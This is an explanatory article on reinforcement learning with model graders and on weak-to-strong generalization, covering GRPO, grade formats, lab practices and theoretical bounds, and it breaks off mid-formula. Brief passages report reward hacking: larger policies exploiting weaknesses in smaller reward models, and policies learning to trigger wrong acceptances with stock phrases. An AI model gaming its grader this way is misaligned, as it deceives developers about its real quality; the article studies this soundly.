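# Training a reasoning model on grades from a weaker or a stronger model

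## What does it mean to train one model on another model's grades?

A language model first learns by predicting large amounts of text. Developers then shape how it answers in a second phase called post-training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and much of its post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a scoring procedure assigns the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on rewards from automatic checks or written criteria as a standard stage of post-training. Sometimes a short program can do the scoring by running a test suite or comparing a final number with an answer key. No such program exists for a proof, an essay or medical advice, so developers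 often use a second language model to do the scoring.

The model being trained is the **policy**, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Here the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up an answer. The **grader** is the model whose labels, scores or verdicts supply the training signal. Papers also call it a judge, a verifier or a reward model. "Weak" and "strong" mean less and more able at the task. The grader can be weaker or stronger than the policy, or it can be the same model.

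### The forms a grade can take

The simplest grade is a class label. The grader sorts an input into one of a few categories, for instance by whether a chess move is the best one available, and the policy learns to give the same label. A whole answer for the policy to imitate gives it more information. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports on a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), written 7B and 32B. It describes an imitation stage with about 2.3 million examples, and the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the reasoning in many of them. A model that supplies such answers is more of a teacher than a grader, but it too can be weaker or stronger than the policy.

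The other forms are judgments on something the policy itself wrote. A scalar score is one number per answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had their graders score each answer with an integer from 0 to 9, then averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigned to each. A grader that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 yields a reward of 7.4, which separates answers more finely than integer scores do.

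A pairwise preference ranks two answers to the same prompt. The grader in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers, and sixteen answers to one prompt form 120 pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons by comparing every answer with one fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B.

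A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. Suppose a prompt is about a drug's side effects, and the rubric gives 5 points for naming a dangerous interaction, 3 for stating the maximum dose and 2 for recommending a visit to a doctor. An answer that names the interaction and recommends seeing a doctor but omits the dose earns 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7. Some rubric systems allow partial credit on a criterion.

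Finally, a grader can mark each step of the reasoning instead of the finished answer. Researchers call this kind of grader a process reward model.

### Grading with and without a reference answer

Many graders receive a reference answer along with the question and the policy's response. The grading prompt in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for example, includes all three and asks for a 1 for a correct response and a 0 for an incorrect one. Much of grading is then comparing the response with the reference answer, so a model that could not solve the problem may still recognize that 3/4 and 0.75 are the same number.

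Without a reference, the grader has to judge correctness on its own. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that grades olympiad proofs without being shown a correct one. It gives 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

This distinction matters when comparing a grader with a policy, because a reference reflects the ability of whoever wrote it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), experts or stronger language models provide the references for one of the baselines. A small grader with such a reference supervises better than its unaided performance would suggest, so an experiment that provides references is little evidence of what the grader could do without them.

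### How grades change the policy

Supervised fine-tuning is the direct way to train a model on labels or by imitation. It raises the probability of each token in the target, regardless of what the model would have written by itself.

With filtering, a model generates many candidate answers, a grader accepts or rejects each, and fine-tuning uses only the accepted ones. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a training set whose mathematical part was filtered this way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote solutions to 95,164 problems, gpt-oss-120b checked them against reference answers, and 545,431 solutions passed. When the grader wrongly accepts a solution, the model is trained to copy a faulty one, whereas a wrong rejection only removes a good solution from the data.

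Training can also use the contrast between a better and a worse answer. The Olmo team found that further imitation of Qwen3 32B's reasoning made their model worse. They then paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained their model to prefer the larger model's answer in each pair, without having a grader compare the two. The 7B model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 69.6 to 74.6, though its score on the easier MATH benchmark fell from 94.4 to 92.4.

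Most of the reinforcement learning in this literature uses **GRPO**, group relative policy optimization, or a variant of it. As *OR Else* (2026) recounts, the method comes from an earlier paper, DeepSeekMath. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to one prompt, the grader gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, and each answer receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. In practice, the denominator includes a safeguard against division by zero. The basic method gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage. Training then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

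Take four answers, A to D, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update pushes the policy toward A and D and away from B and C. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by three instead of four, gets ±0.87. The direction is the same and the step slightly smaller.)

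If all four answers receive a 1, the mean is also 1, so every advantage is 0. The group then contributes no gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the weights. The same happens if all four receive a 0. Such groups waste computation, so the Olmo team removes them and refills the batch. Moshkov and colleagues also make such groups rarer through their choice of problems. They kept the 9,597 proof problems that the starting model solved in one, two or three of four attempts, according to another model's verdicts.

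GRPO therefore uses only the differences between grades on the same prompt. If a grader scores every answer two points too high, the policy trains exactly as it would with accurate grades. The policy learns nothing from a prompt when the grader gives good and bad answers the same score, even if one of the answers is excellent.

### Small graders, large graders, and what size measures

One reason to use a small grader is that it takes less computation. Every answer the policy writes needs a grade, and Liu and colleagues note that a grader that reasons before scoring can take at least as much computation as the policy. They used four machines, each with eight processors, to train the policy and another four to run the grader, for about 120 hours. Another reason is that people may eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study that situation by letting a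 weak model stand in for the human, and they call the result weak-to-strong generalization if the strong model ends up better than its weak supervisor.

In the opposite case, a developer already has a strong model and wants a cheaper one that behaves well. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a 7B policy to write code that reproduces a chart, and compares a 7B grader with a 72B one. The policy scored 78.6 on overall chart likeness without a model's grades, 82.6 with the 7B grader, and 83.7 with the 72B grader. On a measure of low-level detail, the 7B grader lowered the score from 84.8 to 81.0, while the 72B grader left it nearly unchanged at 84.3.

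Parameter count is an imperfect guide to how well a model judges. Within one family, larger models tend to judge better. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tested models that judge answers about images in 25 languages, found that accuracy in the Qwen3-VL family rose from 54.3% at 2B parameters to 68.8% at 32B. But the 4B Qwen3-VL model scored 61.9%, higher than every Gemma-3 and InternVL-3.5 model tested.

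Training a model specifically to judge can outweigh a large difference in size. *R3* (2025) reports that a 4B model trained this way scored 79.9 on a benchmark of reward models, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.5. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), a 4B model also scored higher than an older 70B one, 69.3 to 57.4 on JudgeBench, although both were specialized judges. These tests use fixed sets of answers, however, whereas a policy in training keeps changing what it writes.

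A parameter count can also be ambiguous. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token, so developers give both a total and an active count. For example, 30B-A3B means 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token. In *Lost in Translation*, the 30B-A3B version of Qwen3-VL scored 63.4%, well below the 32B version, which uses all its parameters for every token.

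### What laboratories do

Published reports from 2025 and 2026 contain graders smaller than the policy, larger than it and identical to it.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a general reinforcement learning stage covering more than 20 kinds of task. For some of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct grades the policy's answer against a reference answer. The flagship policy has 235B parameters, of which 22B are active, so the 72B grader has fewer parameters in total but more active ones. The grader is weaker at solving problems, scoring 83.6 on the MATH-500 benchmark against 91.2 for the finished policy with extended reasoning switched off. The reference answers partly compensate for this weakness. Where the Qwen team had no reference answer, they used a separate reward model that they had trained on human preferences.

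NVIDIA changed its grader as its policies grew. For the small Nemotron 3 Nano, it trained a much larger Qwen3 model as the judge. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* later reported that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly a smaller or less capable one, so NVIDIA built a new grader from Ultra itself. This observation came from development work, not a controlled comparison, and NVIDIA enlarged the grader's training data at the same time. It later used an Ultra grader for a much smaller policy (*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, 2026).

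DeepSeek removed the separate grader for tasks that are hard to check. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy grades its own answers to these tasks using rubrics, and training improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and requires few human labels. However, a misconception in the policy can appear in both the answer and the grade.

| Policy (total / active parameters) | Grader | Form of grade | Source |
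|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (235B / 22B) | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (72B, all active) | Score against a reference | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B / 3B) | Qwen3-235B-A22B, trained as a judge | Pairwise, with scores | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, chat specialist (550B / 55B) | Judge built from Ultra | Pairwise, with scores | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (74B / 9B) | Judge built from Ultra | Pairwise, with scores | *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* |
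| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6T / 49B) | The policy itself | Evaluation with rubrics | *DeepSeek-V4* |

### Three worries

A grader can reward only the differences in quality that it detects, so a model trained on its grades might stop improving once the grader misses its remaining flaws. Moshkov and colleagues saw a similar limitation at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their system's internal verifier and an independent jury of models both scored its proofs at roughly 32 points out of 42, but the official graders gave them 30. The whole discrepancy came from two problems on which the models credited proofs that the human graders gave one point each. The authors suspect that model graders share a blind spot. This happened in a competition, not in training, but a policy trained on those grades would be rewarded for the flawed proofs and not pushed toward complete ones.

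Label noise is the simpler problem of graders making mistakes. If the grader wrongly accepts B in the earlier group, the rewards change from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 0, 1, and the advantages become roughly +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58. Training now reinforces a wrong answer instead of discouraging it, and reinforces the two right answers less than before. If such errors are random, correct grades on other groups can outweigh them, and a single number, *J*, summarizes how much signal is left. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the kind of error matters more than its frequency, because a policy can learn to trigger some wrong acceptances with cues such as a stock opening phrase.

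The remaining question is whether a policy can become better at the task than its grader. NVIDIA reports suggestive evidence from a related method, in which specialist teachers score every token of a student's own answers. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the student rose from 44.5 to 54.0, above its specialist teacher's 50.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, below the teacher's 32.1. The student had more than ten teachers, and NVIDIA suggests that skills from office tasks carried over to the terminal, so the terminal result does not isolate what one grader can teach. Showing that a policy has surpassed its grader also requires a measure other than that grader's scores, such as hidden tests, human experts or a stronger model kept out of training.

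## Can a stronger model learn more than a weaker model's labels contain?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from classification. A weak model labels a fixed set of examples, a strong model trains on those labels, and researchers check both against held-out true labels. This is simpler than reinforcement learning because the strong model never writes answers for the weak one to grade. Later work builds on the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), where the weak model stands in for a human supervisor. Researchers in this area usually call the grader "the teacher" or "the weak supervisor", and the policy "the student".

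### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels for half of a dataset. This model is the teacher. It labels the other half, and a much larger pretrained model trains on those labels, mistakes included. They also train the large model on true labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They call that result the strong ceiling. The **performance gap recovered** (PGR) compares the three:

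$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones.

In one of the paper's image experiments, AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A student built on a stronger network, DINO ResNet-50, reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with true labels. It gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 58%. A still stronger student, DINO ViT-B/8, reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels, a PGR of only 41.5%. The second student was more accurate, but it fell further short of its accuracy with true labels. PGR measures how much of a student's ability the weak labels bring out, so a higher PGR does not imply a better model.

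The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR | What improved it |
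|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when the gap was small | Falls | Training models of intermediate size in sequence |
| Reward modelling | Around 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | Extra training on the text of the responses |

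Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every pairing, which is the paper's best-known finding. But they recovered the least of the performance gap in reward modelling, the task closest to the subject here because a reward model is itself a grader. Extra training on the responses, without the human preferences, raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on that task by 10 to 20 points. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of these reward models. They did not train a policy against them, and they list as an open question whether a reward model with a high PGR would be robust to such training.

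The confidence loss had the largest effect. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student toward the teacher's label. The modified version pulls it toward a blend of that label and the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{teacher's probability} + \alpha\cdot\text{student's rounded answer}$$

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Once α reaches 0.75, if the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student leans clearly toward yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student can keep its answer despite the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, whose own answers are less reliable. The method also sets the rounding threshold so that half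 of each batch is rounded to yes, which assumes that the developer knows roughly how common each answer is. That assumption is reasonable for balanced yes-or-no questions but has no obvious counterpart for essays or proofs.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes two ways its set-up may make the result look better than it is. The first is pretraining leakage. Pretraining data contain a lot of competent human work on tasks like these, so a student may only need a hint about which familiar task it faces. Superhuman skills might be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because the DINO networks had never seen a class label before AlexNet supplied them. The second concern, which matters a lot for the theory, is that future models may be much better at imitating human mistakes than these students were at imitating small models.

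### How a student corrects labels and fills gaps

A pretrained student can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on because it already groups similar inputs together, so the labels only have to identify which group is which. A student that learned everything from the labels could hardly be more accurate than they are.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, formalize this idea as a theorem and test it with a crude teacher. The task is to decide whether a film review is positive. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label.

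A student that only counts words can match this teacher perfectly by putting all its weight on the same two words. It then repeats every mistake and has no basis for classifying the reviews the teacher left unlabelled. A student that works from a pretrained representation of meaning, in which paraphrases lie close together, can correct some of these mistakes. Suppose a negative review sarcastically calls the acting "incredible" and the teacher labels it positive. Many of its paraphrases have correct negative labels, and a student that treats paraphrases alike would get those wrong too if it reproduced the teacher's mistake. It fits the majority of the labels by classifying them all as negative, including the sarcastic review. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction. The same mechanism lets the student label similar reviews that the teacher skipped, which they call coverage expansion.

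Their bound applies to one class at a time. For a student that gives the same answer to all paraphrases of an input, it is:

$$\text{student's error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Here *d* is the share of the teacher's labels that the student disagrees with, and α is now the teacher's error rate. The expansion, *c*, measures how well the correctly and wrongly labelled inputs connect. Roughly, any sizeable fraction of the correctly labelled inputs must have neighbours among at least *c* times that fraction of the wrongly labelled ones. If the teacher errs on 20% of inputs, the student disagrees with 20% of labels and *c* is 0.8, the student's error is at most 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 16%, which is lower than the teacher's. If *c* is 0.5, the bound is 25%, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. The student corrects mistakes that are surrounded by correct labels, but it can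 still learn those that form a region of their own.

The film reviews contained one case of each. On truly negative reviews, the estimated expansion was 0.85. The two-word rule was wrong 11% of the time, and the student was wrong at most 4% of the time over five training runs. On truly positive reviews, the estimated expansion was only 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than the rule, with an error rate of 35% against 33%. For reviews the rule had skipped, the student's worst error rates were 16% and 29%, far better than guessing. A tighter version of the bound predicted both the success and the failure, which makes the experiment useful even though it is small. The authors estimated the expansion with a heuristic because the exact value is intractable to compute.

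### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

How much better than its teacher should the student become? Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a strikingly simple answer for tasks where the model predicts a number:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The errors are average squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the trained student's predictions and the teacher's labels. So the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

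An example with two inputs shows how this can happen. The true answer is twice the input, but the weak teacher always answers 5. The student can only learn to multiply the input by a fixed number, and the multiplier that best fits the teacher's labels is 3.

| Input | Truth | Teacher's label | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The teacher's squared errors are 9 and 1, an average of 5. The student's are 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. The misfit is the average of 4 and 1, also 2.5, and 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, as the formula requires. The student halved the average error without seeing a true answer, because it could not learn the constant 5. It did worse than the teacher on the second input, which is possible because the guarantee covers only the average.

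The proof is essentially Pythagoras' theorem. The functions the student could learn form a region, with the truth inside it and the teacher outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning it contains every blend of any two of its members, the lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the trained student to the teacher plus the squared distance from the trained student to the truth.

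This result assumes that the truth lies inside the region, the region is convex, the loss is squared error, and the student finds the best fit over all inputs, not just a sample. Charikar and colleagues relax the first and last assumptions, which adds error terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the number of labels grows. Convexity holds when developers train only a final linear layer on a frozen network, but it generally fails when they fine-tune the whole network. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. They also remove the convexity assumption by making the student a blend of *k* strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as *k* grows.

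Disagreeing with the teacher helps a student only if the student's own way of representing the problem is closer to the truth, and you can't tell from the misfit alone whether it is. When Charikar and colleagues ran their simulation backwards, with the better model as teacher, the misfit matched what the student lost. In another variant, they gave both models too little pretraining data, and the eight-layer network ended up with a worse representation than the two-layer one. The nominally strong student again lost accuracy by departing from its teacher.

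### Why the student does not simply copy the mistakes

If learning is Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs each hypothesis by its prior plausibility and by how well it predicts the data, it is puzzling that a stronger student doesn't become a perfect copy of its weaker teacher. The hypothesis "each label is what this small model would output" predicts every label, because the small model produced them all, while "each label is the truth" fails wherever the small model is wrong. A more capable student should be better at discovering the accurate hypothesis.

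With unlimited weak labels, the student should learn to imitate its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, which Burns and colleagues note would give a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. With limited data, the result depends on how many labels it takes for copying to become the better explanation of them. Suppose the teacher errs on 20% of examples. The hypothesis that the labels are the truth with a fifth flipped at random incurs about 0.72 bits of surprise per label, while a perfect copy of the teacher incurs none. But the copying hypothesis has to specify all the teacher's peculiar mistakes, which makes it less plausible at the start. If specifying them takes 10,000 extra bits (an invented figure), copying becomes the more plausible hypothesis after about 13,900 labels. Before that, the student does better by treating the mistakes as noise. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian inference,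 but the calculation shows why it matters how hard the mistakes are for this particular student to describe.

Burns and colleagues varied how easily the student could learn the teacher's mistakes. When they replaced those mistakes with random flips at the same error rate, there was no pattern to learn, and students became much more accurate than their labels. When they built a teacher from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce it exactly, the student barely improved on it. In the most extreme version, they added a sentence to every prompt stating the teacher's verdict, so copying took almost no learning. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which had reached a PGR of around 0.8 on the original tasks, it was only 0.046.

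The mistakes of real small models fall between these extremes. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had picked up some of the errors. When the size gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, sometimes well before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theoretical bounds that the teacher should be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

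Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. In terms of the calculation, more pretraining seems to make the truth easier to describe without making a small model's errors easier to describe. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human teachers. A model pretrained on a lot of human writing could have learned what people get wrong, so copying their mistakes might be only slightly harder than learning the truth. This is why the authors worry that their results are too optimistic.

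### What the student inherits

Some of the teacher's errors pass to the student no matter how carefully it is trained. Suppose house prices depend on floor area and location, which are unrelated, and the teacher has information only about floor area, so its labels do not vary with location. Even a student with an excellent representation of location will learn from these labels that location has no effect on price.

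Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version. They compare a student trained on weak labels with the same student trained on true ones, and show that the average squared difference between their predictions is approximately

$$\left\lVert P_s\,(I - P_w)\,\frac{y}{\sqrt{n}} \right\rVert^2$$

where *y* is the list of the *n* true labels. The factor $I - P_w$ keeps the part of the truth that the teacher's representation cannot express, and $P_s$ keeps whatever the student could have expressed of that part. The formula therefore measures what the student was able to learn and the teacher was unable to show it. If the teacher is wrong in ways the student cannot express either, those errors drop out.

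Their worked example contains both kinds of error. The truth is a random quantity with variance 1. The teacher sees a noisy version of it, 60% signal and 40% noise, and its best prediction is 0.6 times the truth plus some leftover noise. Its error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from scaling the truth down to 0.6 and 0.24 comes from the noise. The student sees the signal clearly and has no general feature that tracks the noise, so it learns to predict 0.6 times the truth. It keeps the scaling error but not the noise error, which leaves an error of 0.16. The misfit between student and teacher on new inputs is 0.24, which equals the drop in error, as the formula of Charikar and colleagues predicts.

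The student in this example also fits the noisy training labels almost perfectly. It memorizes them using many tiny random features that barely affect its predictions on new inputs, which is called benign overfitting. So overfitting to weak labels does harm only when the student fits the errors using features it generalizes from. This qualifies the advice to stop early, although accuracy declined in Burns and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that harmful errors are common in practice. Xue and colleagues also turned the formula into a score that requires no true labels. The score closely tracked student error across 150 small molecular models and 52 language models, including a set-up in which they fine-tuned every weight of a 7B student.

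Even a student guaranteed to beat its teacher may not reach the truth. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that two popular methods can permanently fall short of it. They model a language model as a mixture of ways of responding, which they call concepts. The untuned strong model executes every concept well but uses them in the wrong proportions, while the weak labels reflect the right proportions but poor execution. Training the student on weak labels, even mixed with data from the strong model itself, combines two biased sources, and the bias remains however much data there is.

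Label refinement tries to avoid this. The developer shows the strong model some of the weak model's examples and has it write new labels in its own words, then trains on those. Execution is now good, but the strong model must infer the intended concept from flawed examples. If it infers the right one 90% of the time, then 10% of the refined labels come from a wrong concept, and refining labels for more questions leaves that share unchanged. Somerstep and colleagues show that another procedure does converge on the truth from the same data, so under their assumptions the information is there and the usual methods fail to extract it. They describe that procedure as idealized and possibly impractical. Their small test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agrees with the theory as far as it goes. GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' answers, and refinement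 did less well than training on a capable model's answers. (Written solutions bring difficulties of their own, since a chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step.)

A student's learning is also limited when the teacher can handle only part of the task. Burns and colleagues tested this in isolation by giving students correct labels for easy chess puzzles only. The students improved on the test set as a whole. On hard puzzles, those rated above 2000 on the Elo scale used for chess players, they did no better than the same models without any fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. All the labels were correct, so the failure came purely from the difference between the training and test puzzles. Including harder examples in training generally raised accuracy on language tasks too, although large models trained on easy examples often did well. In the film reviews, where coverage expansion did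 occur, the unlabelled reviews had close paraphrases among the labelled ones, but a hard chess puzzle is probably not a paraphrase of an easy one.

### The most accurate teacher may not be the best

If students inherit some of a teacher's errors and filter out others, the teacher's accuracy only partly determines how useful it is to the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes this for students that learn a linear function on fixed features. It splits each teacher's squared error into a part the student can represent, which the student inherits in full, and a part the student cannot represent, which disappears.

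In one of their examples, teachers with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6. These numbers are consistent with a teacher error made up of components of 4 and 1, and a student that would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. A student that inherits the small component has an error of 2 + 1 = 3. One that inherits the large component has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its teacher's. By the same reasoning, a more accurate teacher with a total error of 4, all of it inheritable, would also produce a student with an error of 6, so a developer who chose it over the teacher whose student ends at 3 would get a worse student.

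To choose among weak teachers, Charikar and colleagues suggest training one student per teacher and keeping the student with the smallest value of teacher's error minus misfit. In a test with eight weak teachers on predicting a chemical property of molecules, this rule picked the best student and ranked the rest roughly but not perfectly. All eight students had a larger error than the idealized formula allows (1.07 against 0.90 for the best student), so the error terms it leaves out are not negligible on real data. The rule also requires some true labels to measure each teacher's error.

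Li and Cai prove that this requirement is unavoidable in general. They construct two possible worlds that differ only in the true labels. The teachers label every input the same way in both worlds, and the trained students are also the same. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish these worlds, and the best way to weight the two teachers differs between them, so any rule that doesn't use true labels must fail in at least one. Agreement among teachers does not help either, because an error they all share does not show up in their disagreements.

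A developer may need only a modest number of true labels, however. Choosing among *m* teachers requires estimating at most *m* − 1 unknown quantities, regardless of how many features the student has. With five teachers, the developer has to estimate at most four quantities, with enough true labels for each to average out the noise.

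## What changes when the weak model supervises step-by-step reasoning?

A label for a chess move is either right or wrong, but a written solution has many steps and can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, for instance when two mistakes cancel out. A written solution also demonstrates a method, so a student that imitates a weak model's solutions may learn a faulty method and then make mistakes on problems the weak model was never given.

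### Learning from a weak model's solutions

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) was an early test. It repeated the set-up of Burns and colleagues, but trained the student, Llama2-70b, on a small model's written solutions to mathematics problems instead of labels. Plain imitation, which had worked for classification, mostly failed. With Gemma-2b as the teacher, the student scored 29.0% on GSM8K, compared with the teacher's 25.2%. The same student scored 72.0% when trained on correct solutions, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) was only 8%. On the harder MATH benchmark the student scored 10.0%, below its teacher's 11.6%.

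In one example of such a mistake, John has five more roommates than twice as many as Bob, and Bob has 10. The weak model overlooks the word "twice", adds 5 to 10 and answers 15. Training a student to imitate this solution also trains it to overlook words in the problem.

Yang and colleagues replaced plain imitation with two stages. In the first, the strong model solves the same problems after seeing four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt. It trains only on problems where both models reach the same final answer, since two models are less likely to agree on a wrong number than on the right one. In the second stage, the improved strong model solves each problem several times. If enough of its attempts share an answer, that answer counts as correct, and the model trains on pairs of a better and a worse solution, one of which always comes from the weak model. For the roommate problem,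 the weak model's solution, with the answer 15, is the worse one, and the strong model's, with the answer 25, is the better one.

With Gemma-2b as the teacher, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 56.0% after the first stage and 64.5% after the second, a PGR of 84%. The weak model's mistakes were useful as examples of what to avoid. In a run with Llama2-7b as the teacher, the second stage added 3.6 points, but nothing when both solutions in each pair came from the student. The method was less dependable on MATH, where one preference-training algorithm lowered accuracy from 14.2% to 11.6% and another raised it to 16.0%.

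### What made a good teacher

Those teachers wrote short solutions, whereas the teachers in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) wrote long chains of reasoning. These teachers had 0.5B to 14B parameters and had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The students had 7B to 32B parameters and learned only by imitating the teachers. The paper measures PGR with a different ceiling, which is the same student's performance after reinforcement learning.

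The best-known result comes from a 1.5B teacher and a 7B student, both specialized in mathematics. On MATH, the teacher scored 59.0% and the untrained student 60.2%. The student scored 79.0% after imitating the teacher, compared with 80.2% after reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore achieved 20.0 of the 21.2 points that reinforcement learning gained over the teacher's score, or 94%, and took about a twenty-fifth of the training time.

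This is one of the more favourable cases, and it relied on an answer key: the student was trained only on solutions whose final answer was correct. Without that filter, the student scored 71.2% and recovered 58%. For a 14B student with the same teacher and the filter, the average over five benchmarks was 71%.

The share of the gap recovered can also be positive when training makes the student less accurate. When the 7B student imitated all the solutions of a 0.5B teacher, its accuracy fell from 60.2% to 52.0%. The share recovered is still 41%, because it is measured from the teacher's score of 32.2% rather than the student's original accuracy.

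Whether the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning mattered more than its size or accuracy. A 32B teacher without that training scored 42.5% on a set of 40 competition problems, and the 7B student that imitated it scored 40.0%. A 1.5B teacher with that training scored 27.5%, but its student scored 52.5%. On MATH, the first student scored 67.2% and the second scored 71.2%.

Even solutions with wrong answers helped. The 7B student averaged 30.7% over the five benchmarks before training, 43.8% after imitating only wrong solutions, and 50.8% after imitating only correct ones. An example from the paper suggests why. The problem reduces to finding the last digit of a sum of tenth powers. The weak teacher found the right sum but wrote that 5¹⁰ ends in 0 instead of 5. The student used a wrong formula before training, but afterward it used the teacher's method and got the arithmetic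 right. A student can correct a slip like this more easily than a habit of skipping words, because the method is sound.

### Transferring what training changed

Imitating a weaker teacher can make a student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7B student that scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 competition and a 1.5B teacher that scored 51.3%. They first used ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probability for each next token. The student's score fell to about 50%.

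Their alternative compares the small model with itself before and after its reinforcement learning. For each token *v* that the student might write next, after the text *s* so far, the reward is

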